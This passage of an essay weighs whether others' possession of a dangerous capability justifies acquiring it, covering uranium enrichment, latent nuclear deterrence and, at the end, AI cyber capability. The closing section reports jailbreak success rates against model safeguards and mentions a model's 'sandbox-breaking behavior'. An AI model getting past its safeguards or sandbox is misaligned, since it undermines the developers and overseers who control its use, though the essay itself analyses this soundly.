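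Green's reply, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991), refers to his reading of Kant's categorical imperative as a "legislative" metaphor. The categorical imperative is the principle that one should act only on rules one could will for everyone. On this reading, someone deciding what to do is in the position of a legislator, which fits the publicity test well. A legislator can permit an act in certain circumstances without thinking that its popularity makes it right. Holley's *Everyone's Doing It* (1997) returned to the relation between common practice and moral judgement.

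Green's conditions are more vulnerable to a different objection. If a thousand people each cause slightly more harm, each can say that their own increase was not significant, although together they do a great deal of damage. Anyone who defends a harmful act by saying that it makes no difference faces a similar difficulty.

### "If I do not, someone else will"

A defence related to "everyone is doing it" appeals to what others would do if the actor refused, rather than what they are already doing. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses it. Glover points out that if this were enough, almost any wicked act could be defended, since someone can always be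 found to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet anyone who judges acts by the difference they make will find the argument hard to answer.

Politicians have defended arms sales by arguing that buyers could get the weapons elsewhere. After Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that the police could buy the gas from the United States. According to Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023), the Trump administration made a similar argument in 2019, after Congress voted to halt weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

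Glover answers by looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job might do useful research instead, which the person who replaces him might not have done. If he refuses on moral grounds, he may slightly discourage colleagues from such work, whereas the other applicants, had he taken the job, would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. He can also campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

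These effects don't always settle the matter. Glover describes another scientist who has little influence over colleagues, a large family to support and almost no prospect of other work. Refusing the job would cause serious hardship and achieve very little, so the side effects may favour taking it. Glover contrasts such people with Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, whose refusal to go along with others could make an enormous difference because many people paid attention to him.

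Some critics think it is a mistake to count effects at all. Glover discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by this principle but worries that others may suffer because of their refusal to do wrong themselves. He cites a case by Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. If the visitor refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

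Green thinks we must also consider who learns from the visitor's choice. Giving in would invite others to use the same threat to make people commit violence. This shows that an act can have consequences even when the immediate victim would have died anyway, though it does not show that the visitor should refuse, since saving nineteen lives is a strong reason to give in.

Christensen (2022), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, examines the argument as arms sellers use it. A buyer usually has some reason to choose one supplier over another, such as a lower price or better weapons, so Christensen would presume that a sale makes a difference until the seller shows otherwise. It isn't enough for the seller to say that other suppliers exist. The seller also needs to know:

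- how much of each product the buyer wants, and when
- whether other suppliers could deliver that much in time
- whether their governments might refuse or revoke the export licences
- what they would charge, since a cheaper sale leaves the buyer with money for more weapons.

The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) also casts doubt on the idea that customers cut off by the United States would quickly find new suppliers.

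In nuclear policy, this argument works much better for states that sell enrichment plants than for states that want one. If the United States refused to build a plant in Saudi Arabia, Saudi Arabia might buy one from Russia or China. An American official could say that an American-run plant was the less harmful option, which is Green's fifth condition. To support that claim, the official would have to show that Russia or China would sell a plant, and with weaker controls. But if a country decides not to build a plant for its own reactors, nobody else builds one in its place, so its decision changes the number of plants.

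### When one contribution makes a difference

The risk from one more plant might still seem negligible beside the risk from all the existing ones. Glover answers this kind of reasoning with a story in which 100 villagers sit down to lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. One hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to the harm of taking one whole lunch.

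Glover contrasts such cases with elections, which have a sharp threshold. If a candidate wins by a thousand votes, one vote fewer would not have changed the result. In the village, each bean taken makes the villagers a little hungrier, so taking another is never harmless.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers harms that would happen even if one of the people involved had held back. In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. Parfit replies that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He limits the responsible group to the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, the group could include someone uninvolved,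 since the man would also have lived if that person and both gunmen had all acted differently.

Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) that Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about such cases. Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft called *What We Together Do* (1988) that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to believe that he is killing someone, which is enough to make his act wrong in the ordinary sense. On this view, an actor should consider the likely effects of its own act, including the chance that others will act differently. The draft distinguishes three situations, shown here with reasons for abstaining that follow from his view.

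| If one actor alone held back | Example | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Things would be better | Each of many drivers fails to repair the device that cleans his car's exhaust | Yes, even if nobody could notice the difference |
| Nothing would change | Two people shoot a man, and either shot would kill him | Yes, if there is any chance that the other will hold back too |
| Things would be worse | Two people have settled on the second-best plan, and changing it helps only if both change | No, unless they can agree to change together |

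Enrichment is mostly like the polluting cars. Every new plant gives another government the means to make bomb material, and that government's intentions may change. That risk remains even if other plants already exist.

It is also unsafe to ignore the risk because it is small. Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers who disregard any danger with a chance of one in a million or less. If there are many reactors, each with many components that have such a chance of failing catastrophically on any day, a catastrophe will come fairly soon. Suppose that every enrichment plant carries a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year (an invented figure) that its owner will use it to make a bomb. Over 50 years, the chance for one plant is about 5%. With 20 such plants, the chance that at least one owner makes a bomb is about 63% if the risks are independent. Yet each of the 20 governments could correctly say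 that its own plant was very unlikely to be used for a bomb in any given year.

Holding back alone can also be disastrous. Glover considers a state in a nuclear standoff that disarms by itself because it would be good if every state disarmed. It may be destroyed, because the other states kept their weapons. An actor therefore can't ignore what others are doing. But Glover's state gives up the weapons that deter an enemy, and a state that buys its reactor fuel abroad is seldom in such danger.

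### A medium-sized state that wants to enrich

Suppose a state imports the fuel for its eight power reactors, has no nuclear weapons and has a clean inspection record. Its government wants to build an enrichment plant because other states have them, though it admits that every new plant adds to the risk of another nuclear-armed state.

It is doubtful that everyone is doing it, since only five states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium. Nearly all the others refrain, and most of them have accepted inspections. Hobbes thought people should keep the rules when they have some assurance that others will, and states are close to that situation.

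The government would then have to show that it faces a serious loss it cannot avoid, which is the weakest part of its case. It could sign long contracts with suppliers in several countries, store fuel for a few years or buy a share in a jointly owned plant. The IAEA's fuel bank could supply eight large reactors for about half a year. If the industry view that Carlson reported is right, and an enrichment plant pays only when it serves at least 20 reactors, the state would even save money by not building one. Its case would be stronger if suppliers had cut it off for political reasons and it could not replace them. A country with a reactor fleet as large as South Korea's would also have a better argument on cost. A government might instead say that it needs the option of a bomb to protect itself, but that is a separate argument about security.

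It would be easier to show that the plant causes others little additional harm. A plant that produces only 5%-enriched fuel, under close inspection and with sealed foreign centrifuges, adds much less risk than a national plant that the state could reconfigure. But the government can't settle this alone, since its neighbours would bear much of the risk and Green requires an impartial comparison.

Whether other states would follow a government's example and build an enrichment plant depends on the region. In a quiet region, perhaps none would. In the Middle East, the UAE may ask for better terms if another state in the region gets them, so states there could quickly cite one country's plant to justify their own. The publicity test makes the condition harder to meet in any region, because the government has to imagine a rule that lets every state with a few reactors and a clean record enrich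 uranium. The harm from that rule could be much greater than the harm from one plant.

The government would probably be right that other states would not abstain just because it did. The UAE renounced enrichment in 2009, but Saudi Arabia still sought it. Even so, the state has no duty to build a plant, because its restraint would not lead anyone else to enrich more dangerously. It might, however, have a duty to take part in a jointly owned plant with strong inspections if its neighbours would otherwise each build their own.

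On these facts, the state may not enrich uranium merely because others do. The decisive reason is that it has other ways to get fuel. If it had none, and could show that few states would copy it, Green's conditions might permit a small, inspected plant. Even then, the government could have a duty to work for an arrangement that made such plants unnecessary.

### A large state that others copy

A state with 40 reactors, a large export business and many allies would have a much better economic case for enrichment than the medium-sized state. But it would find it much harder to meet the conditions about influence.

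Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant in the medium-sized state would make each of three neighbours 5 percentage points more likely to start a programme. That adds 0.15 programmes on average, for a total of 1.15 including the state's own. Suppose also that twelve countries watch the large state, and that a plant there would make each of them 15 points more likely to start a programme. That adds 1.8 on average, for a total of 2.8, so most of the programmes resulting from the large state's decision would be in other countries. The example leaves out any further states that might copy the imitators, but it shows how two governments could build identical plants and be responsible for very different amounts of risk.

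Some evidence suggests that people copy bad behaviour. *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* cites laboratory games in which participants tend to share less money with others when they hear that earlier participants were selfish. These findings may not apply to governments, which have their own reasons for wanting enrichment. Still, an official who wants a plant can use a respected country's decision to argue that enrichment is normal. Glover warned that such effects can build on themselves, like a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives others more reason to sell.

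It is also harder for a large state to claim that its restraint would achieve nothing, though the claim may still be true. Japan went ahead with its reprocessing plant at Tokai just after President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in the United States, which is evidence against assuming that others will follow a powerful state. But Carter weakened his example by agreeing to the plant, so we can't infer from this episode what consistent restraint would have achieved.

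Influence also makes a loss easier to avoid. A large state can demand reliable contracts, finance a shared plant or persuade suppliers to guarantee fuel to everyone who gives up enrichment. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that doing the best one can given what others are doing isn't always enough. If a group could achieve something better together, and one member could persuade the others to join in, that member ought to do so. A large state could, for example, offer to put its plants under joint control if others did the same. It would keep its plants if the others refused, so it would not have to disarm alone like the state in Glover's example.

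The argument from adoption is therefore most persuasive when made by an actor with little effect on how many others adopt the capability. An influential state that says "everyone is doing it" may be describing a practice it helped to spread. In nuclear policy, this roughly reverses the usual view of who may have the capability. Several of the states that now enrich uranium are among the most influential in the world, so the argument excuses them less than it excuses many of the countries they refuse.

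## Whether others' possession creates a security need

The security version of the argument from adoption is that a rival's capability puts a country in danger, and that having the same capability would make it safer. This is harder to dismiss than the claim that everyone is doing it, because protection from a feared neighbour is harder to obtain than reactor fuel, which a state can usually buy abroad. Whether it is a good reason to develop the capability depends on what the government would do if the rival lacked it.

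### Three situations that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, offers a simple way to separate the cases. Each table below scores the results for one state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). "Develop" can mean building a bomb or a plant that would make one possible.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the state would most like to have the capability alone:

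| | Rival abstains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 3 | 1 |
| State develops | 4 | 2 |

The state does better by developing the capability whether or not its rival does. If the rival has the same payoffs, both develop and get 2 each, although each would have had 3 if both had abstained. The state may cite the rival's programme to justify its own, but that programme isn't the reason, because the state would have gone ahead anyway. A promise by the rival to abstain would not change the state's choice, since developing alone is the outcome it wants most. A penalty would, for instance sanctions that reduced its payoff from developing by more than one point.

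In an assurance game, the state would prefer that neither side had the capability, but it doesn't want to be the only one without it:

| | Rival abstains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 4 | 1 |
| State develops | 3 | 2 |

Now developing is better only if the rival develops, so the rival's adoption is a real reason to develop, and a credible promise from the rival to abstain would remove it. The promise need not be certain. If the chance that the rival will develop is *p*, and we treat the scores as amounts, abstaining averages 4 − 3*p* and developing averages 3 − *p*. Abstaining is better as long as *p* is below one half. Other scores would change that limit, but the state's choice would still depend on what it believes about its rival.

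The others who have the capability may also be friends. If an ally's weapons protect the state, it can save itself the cost and danger of a programme:

| | Ally does not protect the state | Ally's capability protects the state |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 1 | 4 |
| State develops | 2 | 3 |

On security grounds, an ally's adoption is a reason not to develop the capability if the state thinks the ally will probably protect it. Russia and the United States are both nuclear-armed, for example, but Russia's weapons give Poland a reason to want its own, while American weapons give it a reason not to. A government therefore can't show that it has a security need just by citing the number of nuclear-armed states.

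To tell an assurance game from a prisoner's dilemma, we can ask what the government would do if its rival verifiably gave the capability up. Some leaders have said that their choice would depend on what other countries did. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* quotes Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who declared in 1961 that his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. In 1974 the Shah of Iran suggested that Iran might have to get nuclear weapons if other countries did. Both statements fit the assurance game, though neither proves what the speaker would have done. Egypt never built a bomb, even though Israel had probably assembled its first by 1967.

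Iran's current position fits the security argument less well. Iran would keep its centrifuges even in the nuclear-weapon-free Middle East it proposes, so Israel's bombs cannot be its whole reason for wanting to enrich uranium.

The NPT works partly by reassuring states, since inspectors check its members' promise to forgo nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton write that states would renounce these weapons only if they could keep the option for an emergency, so the treaty lets them withdraw with ninety days' notice and stockpile bomb material under inspection. That option reassures the state that holds it but may alarm its neighbors.

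### How an unbuilt bomb is supposed to deter

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from acting by threatening to make the action costly or unsuccessful. A state without a bomb might seem to have nothing nuclear to threaten with, but Fuhrmann describes three ways in which latent capability could deter:

- **By proliferation.** The state threatens to build a bomb if an adversary attacks it or builds one. The punishment is that the adversary must then live with another nuclear-armed state.
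- **By delayed attack.** The state threatens to build a bomb during a war and use it. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Japan could make at least a crude device within a year.
- **By doubt.** The adversary isn't sure that the state has no bomb yet. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device against his troops.

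The Iraqi case also shows how this can fail. Saddam Hussein began a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991. The American-led coalition attacked despite Schwarzkopf's worries and won by the end of February.

The main weakness of any threat to build a nuclear weapon is delay, because an attacker may win the war or destroy the nuclear plants before the weapon is ready. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month, and no state without nuclear weapons could build one that fast today. Building one is also expensive and likely to bring sanctions, so few adversaries would believe a threat to do so over a minor provocation. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japan's airspace in 2006, nobody expected Japan to respond by building nuclear weapons.

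A latent capability can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants to stop it from getting a bomb.

Fuhrmann thinks latency can still deter under three conditions. The state must be able to make fissile material, which shortens the delay and shows adversaries that the option is serious. It must also reassure adversaries that it is not already building a bomb, because they gain nothing by holding back if they expect it to build one anyway. Finally, the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable.

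Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to use latent nuclear deterrence. All three can make fissile material, and few if any foreign observers think they are secretly racing for a bomb. Their threats could therefore work in a crisis serious enough to make them credible.

All three countries are also American allies, so they would be relatively safe without latency. Germany and the Netherlands share their enrichment company with Britain, which might object if either tried to take over a plant for weapons. A state with a hostile neighbour and no ally easily meets the condition about high stakes, but it has to reassure a neighbour that already suspects it, so the states that most need deterrence may be the least able to get it from latency.

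### What the statistics show

Many leaders believe that latency deters. Two former Japanese defence ministers have said so about Japan's programme. Before North Korea tested a bomb, its officials showed visiting Americans a glass jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen North Korea's "deterrent". But leaders may be wrong, so researchers have looked for a deterrent effect in the historical record.

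In 2015, Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to target latent states in military disputes. Fuhrmann went further in *Reaping Rewards*, a chapter of his 2024 book, and tested the effect of latency on fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and the stationing of American troops.

In a December 2024 talk, Fuhrmann explained the test on foreign policy preferences. He measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. Using a method called difference-in-differences, he compared the change in a pair after one state acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology with the change over the same years in similar pairs where neither did. For example, if the first pair's votes became 15% more alike and the comparison pairs' votes became 5% more alike, he would attribute 10 percentage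 points of the increase to the technology.

The result depended on whether the state seemed to be racing for a bomb. When it showed restraint, the rivals' positions became 8 to 12% more similar for at least six years. When it raced, they became 10 to 32% less similar. States with restrained programmes also had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states that were American allies received more US troops after a delay. Where states did not show restraint, Fuhrmann found arms races, a significant risk of preventive attack and much less reliable deterrence.

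This is better evidence than a list of leaders' opinions, but it has limits. Voting alike at the UN is very different from deciding not to invade. Researchers also had to classify each programme as restrained or not, and a race for the bomb is easier to recognise after it has produced a bomb or led to a war. Governments that show restraint may differ from others in ways that would have improved their relations anyway, and matching similar pairs accounts only for the differences that researchers can measure.

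In a 2017 article, Mehta and Whitlark reached the more pessimistic conclusion that latency invites coercion without deterring other states. They found that states with the technology were not significantly less likely to be targets of military disputes, but were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

The two sets of results may be partly compatible, because Mehta and Whitlark did not separate restrained programmes from races for the bomb. If latency improved relations by 10% for each of two restrained states and worsened them by 20% for a third that was racing, the average effect would be zero, even though latency mattered in all three cases. The studies also differ in their data and methods, so this may not explain the whole disagreement.

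In their later article, Whitlark and Mehta see a clearer benefit in bargaining. During the Cold War, West Germany used its latent capability to get better terms from the United States in exchange for giving up the idea of a bomb. They also describe harms to others. As more states acquire the technology, rivals may start arms races, and even a state with no interest in weapons may find it hard to prove that. In a tense region, such a misunderstanding could lead to war.

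### Ford's doubts

Christopher Ford, who was responsible for non-proliferation at the US State Department during Trump's first term, accepts in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024) that latency deters to some extent. For example, he attributes President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear facilities partly to Iran's closeness to a bomb. He even thinks Japan's latency may be useful if it makes China more cautious, and he prefers it both to a Japan without the capability and to a Japan with a bomb.

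Ford doubts that latency could keep the peace if everyone relied on it. The idea that it could goes back at least to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed an international authority to run dangerous nuclear plants. The report admitted that no guard force could stop a government from seizing the plants on its own territory, so it proposed spreading them among several countries. A state that seized its plants would gain no lasting advantage, because the others could do the same. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell similarly proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them.

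This may be the best security argument for widespread adoption, because each state's capability would protect against cheating by the others. But the states might not be equally fast. Suppose one could build a bomb in two months and its rival needed six. In a crisis, the faster state would be the only one armed for four months, so the slower one would have a reason to start early or to attack the faster state's plants. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states in such a world to hurry to arm for fear of being late.

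Ford's criticism applies mainly to a world with no assembled nuclear weapons, so it doesn't refute Fuhrmann's claim that a few restrained states gain some protection in a world that still has thousands. But it does weaken the argument of a government that defends its own latency by saying the region would be more stable if everyone had it.

### What the attacks on Iran suggest

Iran had come closer to a bomb than any other state without one, and its leaders expected this to give them some protection. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani once said that Iran's neighbours would draw the "proper conclusion" when it mastered the nuclear fuel cycle. In February 2024 a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation compared its nuclear capability to a car whose engine and gearbox it had already made. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026.

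Ford made his remark about Biden only six months before the first attack. If he was right that latency had helped to restrain Biden, that protection did not last beyond Biden's term.

The attacks fit Fuhrmann's theory in one respect. Iran had fissile material and high stakes, but by enriching to 60% and obstructing inspectors it had failed to reassure its enemies. Threatening to build a bomb if attacked will not deter a government that expects the bomb to be built regardless. Levite and Dalton add that a state can use threshold status as a shield while it attacks or subverts others at a lower level of violence. They see signs of this in Iran's conduct, which would have given its adversaries another reason not to regard the programme as defensive.

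In another respect, the attacks are evidence against the theory. Fuhrmann argued that working enrichment plants are unattractive targets because they are often numerous, dispersed, and dangerous to bomb, and are sometimes buried. Iran's plant at Fordow was about 300 feet under a mountain, and the United States bombed it anyway.

Governments could draw opposite lessons from this. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders might reasonably conclude that stopping short of the bomb left them exposed. North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has invaded it. Iraq and Libya abandoned their programmes, Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and foreign forces later attacked all three. A government that takes this view would try to build a bomb quickly and secretly.

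But the comparison leaves out the risks a state faces while developing a weapon. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, long before either country could have built a weapon. North Korea was unusually well protected while it built its bomb, because it had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. A state without those advantages might be attacked before it finished.

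The opposite lesson is to stay well away from the threshold. Brazil and Japan enrich uranium without anyone threatening to bomb them, and neither Israel nor the United States bombed Iran while it kept to the limits of the 2015 deal. But both also held back for four years after Iran began enriching to 60%, so its enrichment level can't be the whole explanation. One case can't settle which lesson is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if Iran had finished a bomb or had stayed at the deal's 3.67% limit. Iran's case does show that threshold status does not reliably protect a country, and a government that wants that status for safety should weigh the risk of attack.

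### Allies who doubt their protector

More than thirty countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. *Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (Creedon, 2026) traces this arrangement to the 1950s, when President Eisenhower proposed moving US nuclear weapons to Europe. Creedon writes that allies are now more anxious about it than at any time since the Cold War, and that American enthusiasm for it may be fading.

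A promise to fight a nuclear war for another country is hard to believe even in good times. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) explains that a war may threaten the existence of both the protected state and the aggressor, but not that of the guarantor. The United States is also far from the allies it protects and could stay out to avoid retaliation. President Charles de Gaulle did not want to depend on Washington, and France built its own bomb.

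In the third table above, doubts like these move a state from the right-hand column towards the left. Suppose South Koreans' estimate of the chance that the United States would defend them fell from 80% to 40%. With the scores in the table, developing nuclear weapons would become the better choice, even if North Korea had done nothing new. CSIS's *Returning to an Era of Competition and Nuclear Risk* reports that a February 2024 poll by the Chey Institute in Seoul found that over 70% of South Koreans supported an indigenous nuclear weapons programme.

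In April 2024, after Russia had deployed nuclear weapons in Belarus, Polish President Andrzej Duda asked NATO to station nuclear weapons in Poland. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, has said that Poland should pursue a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", a vaguer phrase that could also include building its own weapons. Hosting allied weapons would make the existing protection more credible without adding a nuclear-armed state. A Polish bomb would replace that protection and violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unless Poland withdrew first.

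In June 2026 Finland's parliament amended its nuclear energy law to remove a categorical ban on nuclear weapons. This is a much smaller step than starting a weapons programme, because the NPT still bars Finland from acquiring nuclear weapons. But it shows that a government can respond to danger by removing domestic legal obstacles long before it decides to build anything.

A state that tries to replace its protector's capability with its own may also lose that protector. When South Korea wanted a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised telling Seoul that its whole security relationship with the United States was at stake. In the table, South Korea would have developed the capability and ended up in the left-hand column, and its score would have fallen from 4 to 2.

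Other allies have used the threat of a programme to get more protection. Levite and Dalton report that Sweden's exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s won it civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit American promise to defend it. Italy planned to develop weapons with France and Germany, but instead got a part in NATO's arrangements for sharing American ones. A government that wants latency in order to win protection has a reason to approach the capability only until it gets the guarantee.

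### How one state's capability becomes the next state's reason

Saudi Arabia has threatened to get nuclear weapons if Iran does. The threat is partly meant to discourage Iran, as Nasser's was meant to discourage Israel, but it also shows how adoption can spread. If Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would face the right-hand column of the assurance game. If Saudi Arabia then built one too, its rivals would be in the same position.

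One country's nuclear programme has led to another's in the past, sometimes in a chain. Whitlark and Mehta point out that India began its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, and that India's programme led to Pakistan's. They also trace Iran's programme to its fear of Iraq's and Israel's programmes.

When countries arm in a chain, each responding to another, two rivals often can't solve the problem between themselves. Pakistan might have stopped if India had, but disarming to reassure Pakistan would have left India without nuclear weapons against China. Fuhrmann thinks South Korea could not have prevented North Korea's 2006 nuclear test by promising not to build nuclear weapons, because North Korea was more afraid of the United States.

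Taken literally, Saudi Arabia's condition has not been met, since Iran has no bomb. A Saudi official could reply that starting once Iran has one would be too late. According to Fuhrmann, only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges succeeded, and they took an average of ten years to build a first demonstration plant and fifteen to build a large one. If Saudi Arabia started only after an Iranian test, it might be at a disadvantage for more than a decade. This is a serious argument for latency rather than a bomb.

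The weakness of the argument that Saudi Arabia should start now, because matching an Iranian bomb would take years, is that every state in the region could say the same. Egypt and Turkey would also need years, so by the same reasoning they should start now, and each new plant would make the others' fears more reasonable. The argument also doesn't fit the plant that the US–Saudi agreement allows. Americans would run it, so Saudi Arabia would gain little experience of its own with centrifuges, and the plant would help it match an Iranian bomb only if it seized the plant.

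Long chains of proliferation are less common than people fear. Whitlark and Mehta report that research on such cascades has found mixed effects, with clearer evidence that particular rivals respond to each other. One possible reason is that the odds shrink with each step. If each of three states had a 50% chance of following the one before it, the chance that all three would follow would be one in eight. Alliances have also stopped chains. Japan and South Korea had obvious reasons to respond to the Chinese and North Korean bombs, but both have so far relied on American protection.

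The one-in-eight calculation assumes that each state's decision is affected only by the previous state's. Poland, Finland, South Korea and Japan all depend on the United States for protection, so a loss of faith in that protection would give all of them a reason to reconsider at the same time. Several states could then seek the capability without any of them reacting to another.

### When the belief about the rival is wrong

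A security need based on a rival's capability lasts only as long as the rival has it or is likely to get it. Between about 1958 and 1961, many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. They had some reason to, since in October 1957 the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted of mass-producing missiles. In 1958 US intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

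American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the intelligence estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet missile launchers, and the true number was probably about four. Although the United States was ahead, Kennedy's government continued a large missile buildup, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

A government has good reason to prepare for a rival's missiles before it is certain they exist, because preparing for missiles that don't exist wastes money, while ignoring missiles that do could lead to the country's destruction. But the false alarm about Soviet missiles also led the United States to widen a real missile gap in its own favour. Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for that gap, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. A government that cites a rival's programme to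 justify its own therefore has to keep checking whether the rival's programme exists, and be ready to slow down if it doesn't.

### When the rival's programme ends

The belief about a rival can also be reasonable at first and later stop being true. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on an atomic bomb despite moral objections because he feared that Germany would build one and thought that only the threat of retaliation in kind could stop Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, at Los Alamos. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up their attempt, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of December.

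Rotblat was playing an assurance game. He wanted the Allies to have the bomb only if Germany might get it, so he left the project when that possibility ended. Most of his colleagues stayed. Some wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Those who had joined only because of Germany needed a new reason to continue.

States seldom follow Rotblat's example. South Africa is the only one that has built its own nuclear bombs and then dismantled them all. When President F.W. de Klerk revealed this in 1993, he said the threat had receded because Cuban troops had left Angola, where South Africa had fought them, and the Cold War was over. He also wanted to end his country's isolation, and some observers suspect that his government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors. The reduced threat may therefore not have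 been enough by itself.

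## What it means to hold a dual-use AI capability

The claim that others already have a capability is vaguer for AI models than for uranium enrichment. A government that cites Japan's enrichment programme is referring to plants that inspectors can visit and count. Having an AI model could mean subscribing to it, keeping a copy on one's own computers, training similar models, or using one to break into foreign networks, and a precedent for one of these is not a precedent for the rest.

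Cyber capability is a useful case because its civilian and harmful uses require much the same skill. A model that finds a flaw in a program and writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) helps both an owner trying to fix the program and a criminal trying to attack it. Government institutes also test models for this skill and publish the results.

### Four kinds of holding

Most people who have an advanced model have it only as a service that runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can refuse their requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers under two sets of rules. Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

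If a Fable user asks for an exploit, the safeguards block the request and an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Fable subscriber therefore uses the same model as a Mythos user but holds much less of its cyber capability. Business customers can also have Mythos scan code for flaws through a separate product, without general access to Mythos.

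Such guards are imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards of Astra, the model refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, so about one in twelve succeeded. But a provider can also monitor accounts, set tighter limits for risky customers or withdraw the service. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes announcements that Fable 5 had become unavailable and that access was back. A subscriber is in much the same position as a country that buys its reactor fuel abroad, which gets the civilian benefit but doesn't control the plant that makes the fuel.

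Anyone who has a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer's permission. Developers of open-weight models publish these numbers for anyone to download. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

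Far fewer people can train a model like GLM-5.3 than can download and modify it. Those who download it usually lack the computers, data and engineers to make its successor. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, makes training easier, and Anthropic complains that others do it illicitly with Claude.

Military or intelligence use requires an organisation as well as a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that an attacker must first get into the target's network and then avoid or outpace its defenders (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

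The count of holders depends heavily on which kind the speaker means. For example, these are the countries that had some hold on one skill, building a complete exploit without human help, in autumn 2026:

| Kind of holding | Countries | What the holder has |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a guarded service | Most of the world | Use of a capable model, with safeguards that block most requests for exploits |
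| Possession of weights | Any with an organisation able to download and run GLM-5.3 | A permanent copy with weak safeguards |
| Ability to train such a model | At least 2, the United States and China | The means to make the next model as well |
| Military or intelligence use | 1 in public reports, China | Operators who use AI against real targets |

The last figure comes from Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which says suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen, a consultancy, has a commercial interest in the threat. Still, the figure is probably too low, because states keep such operations secret.

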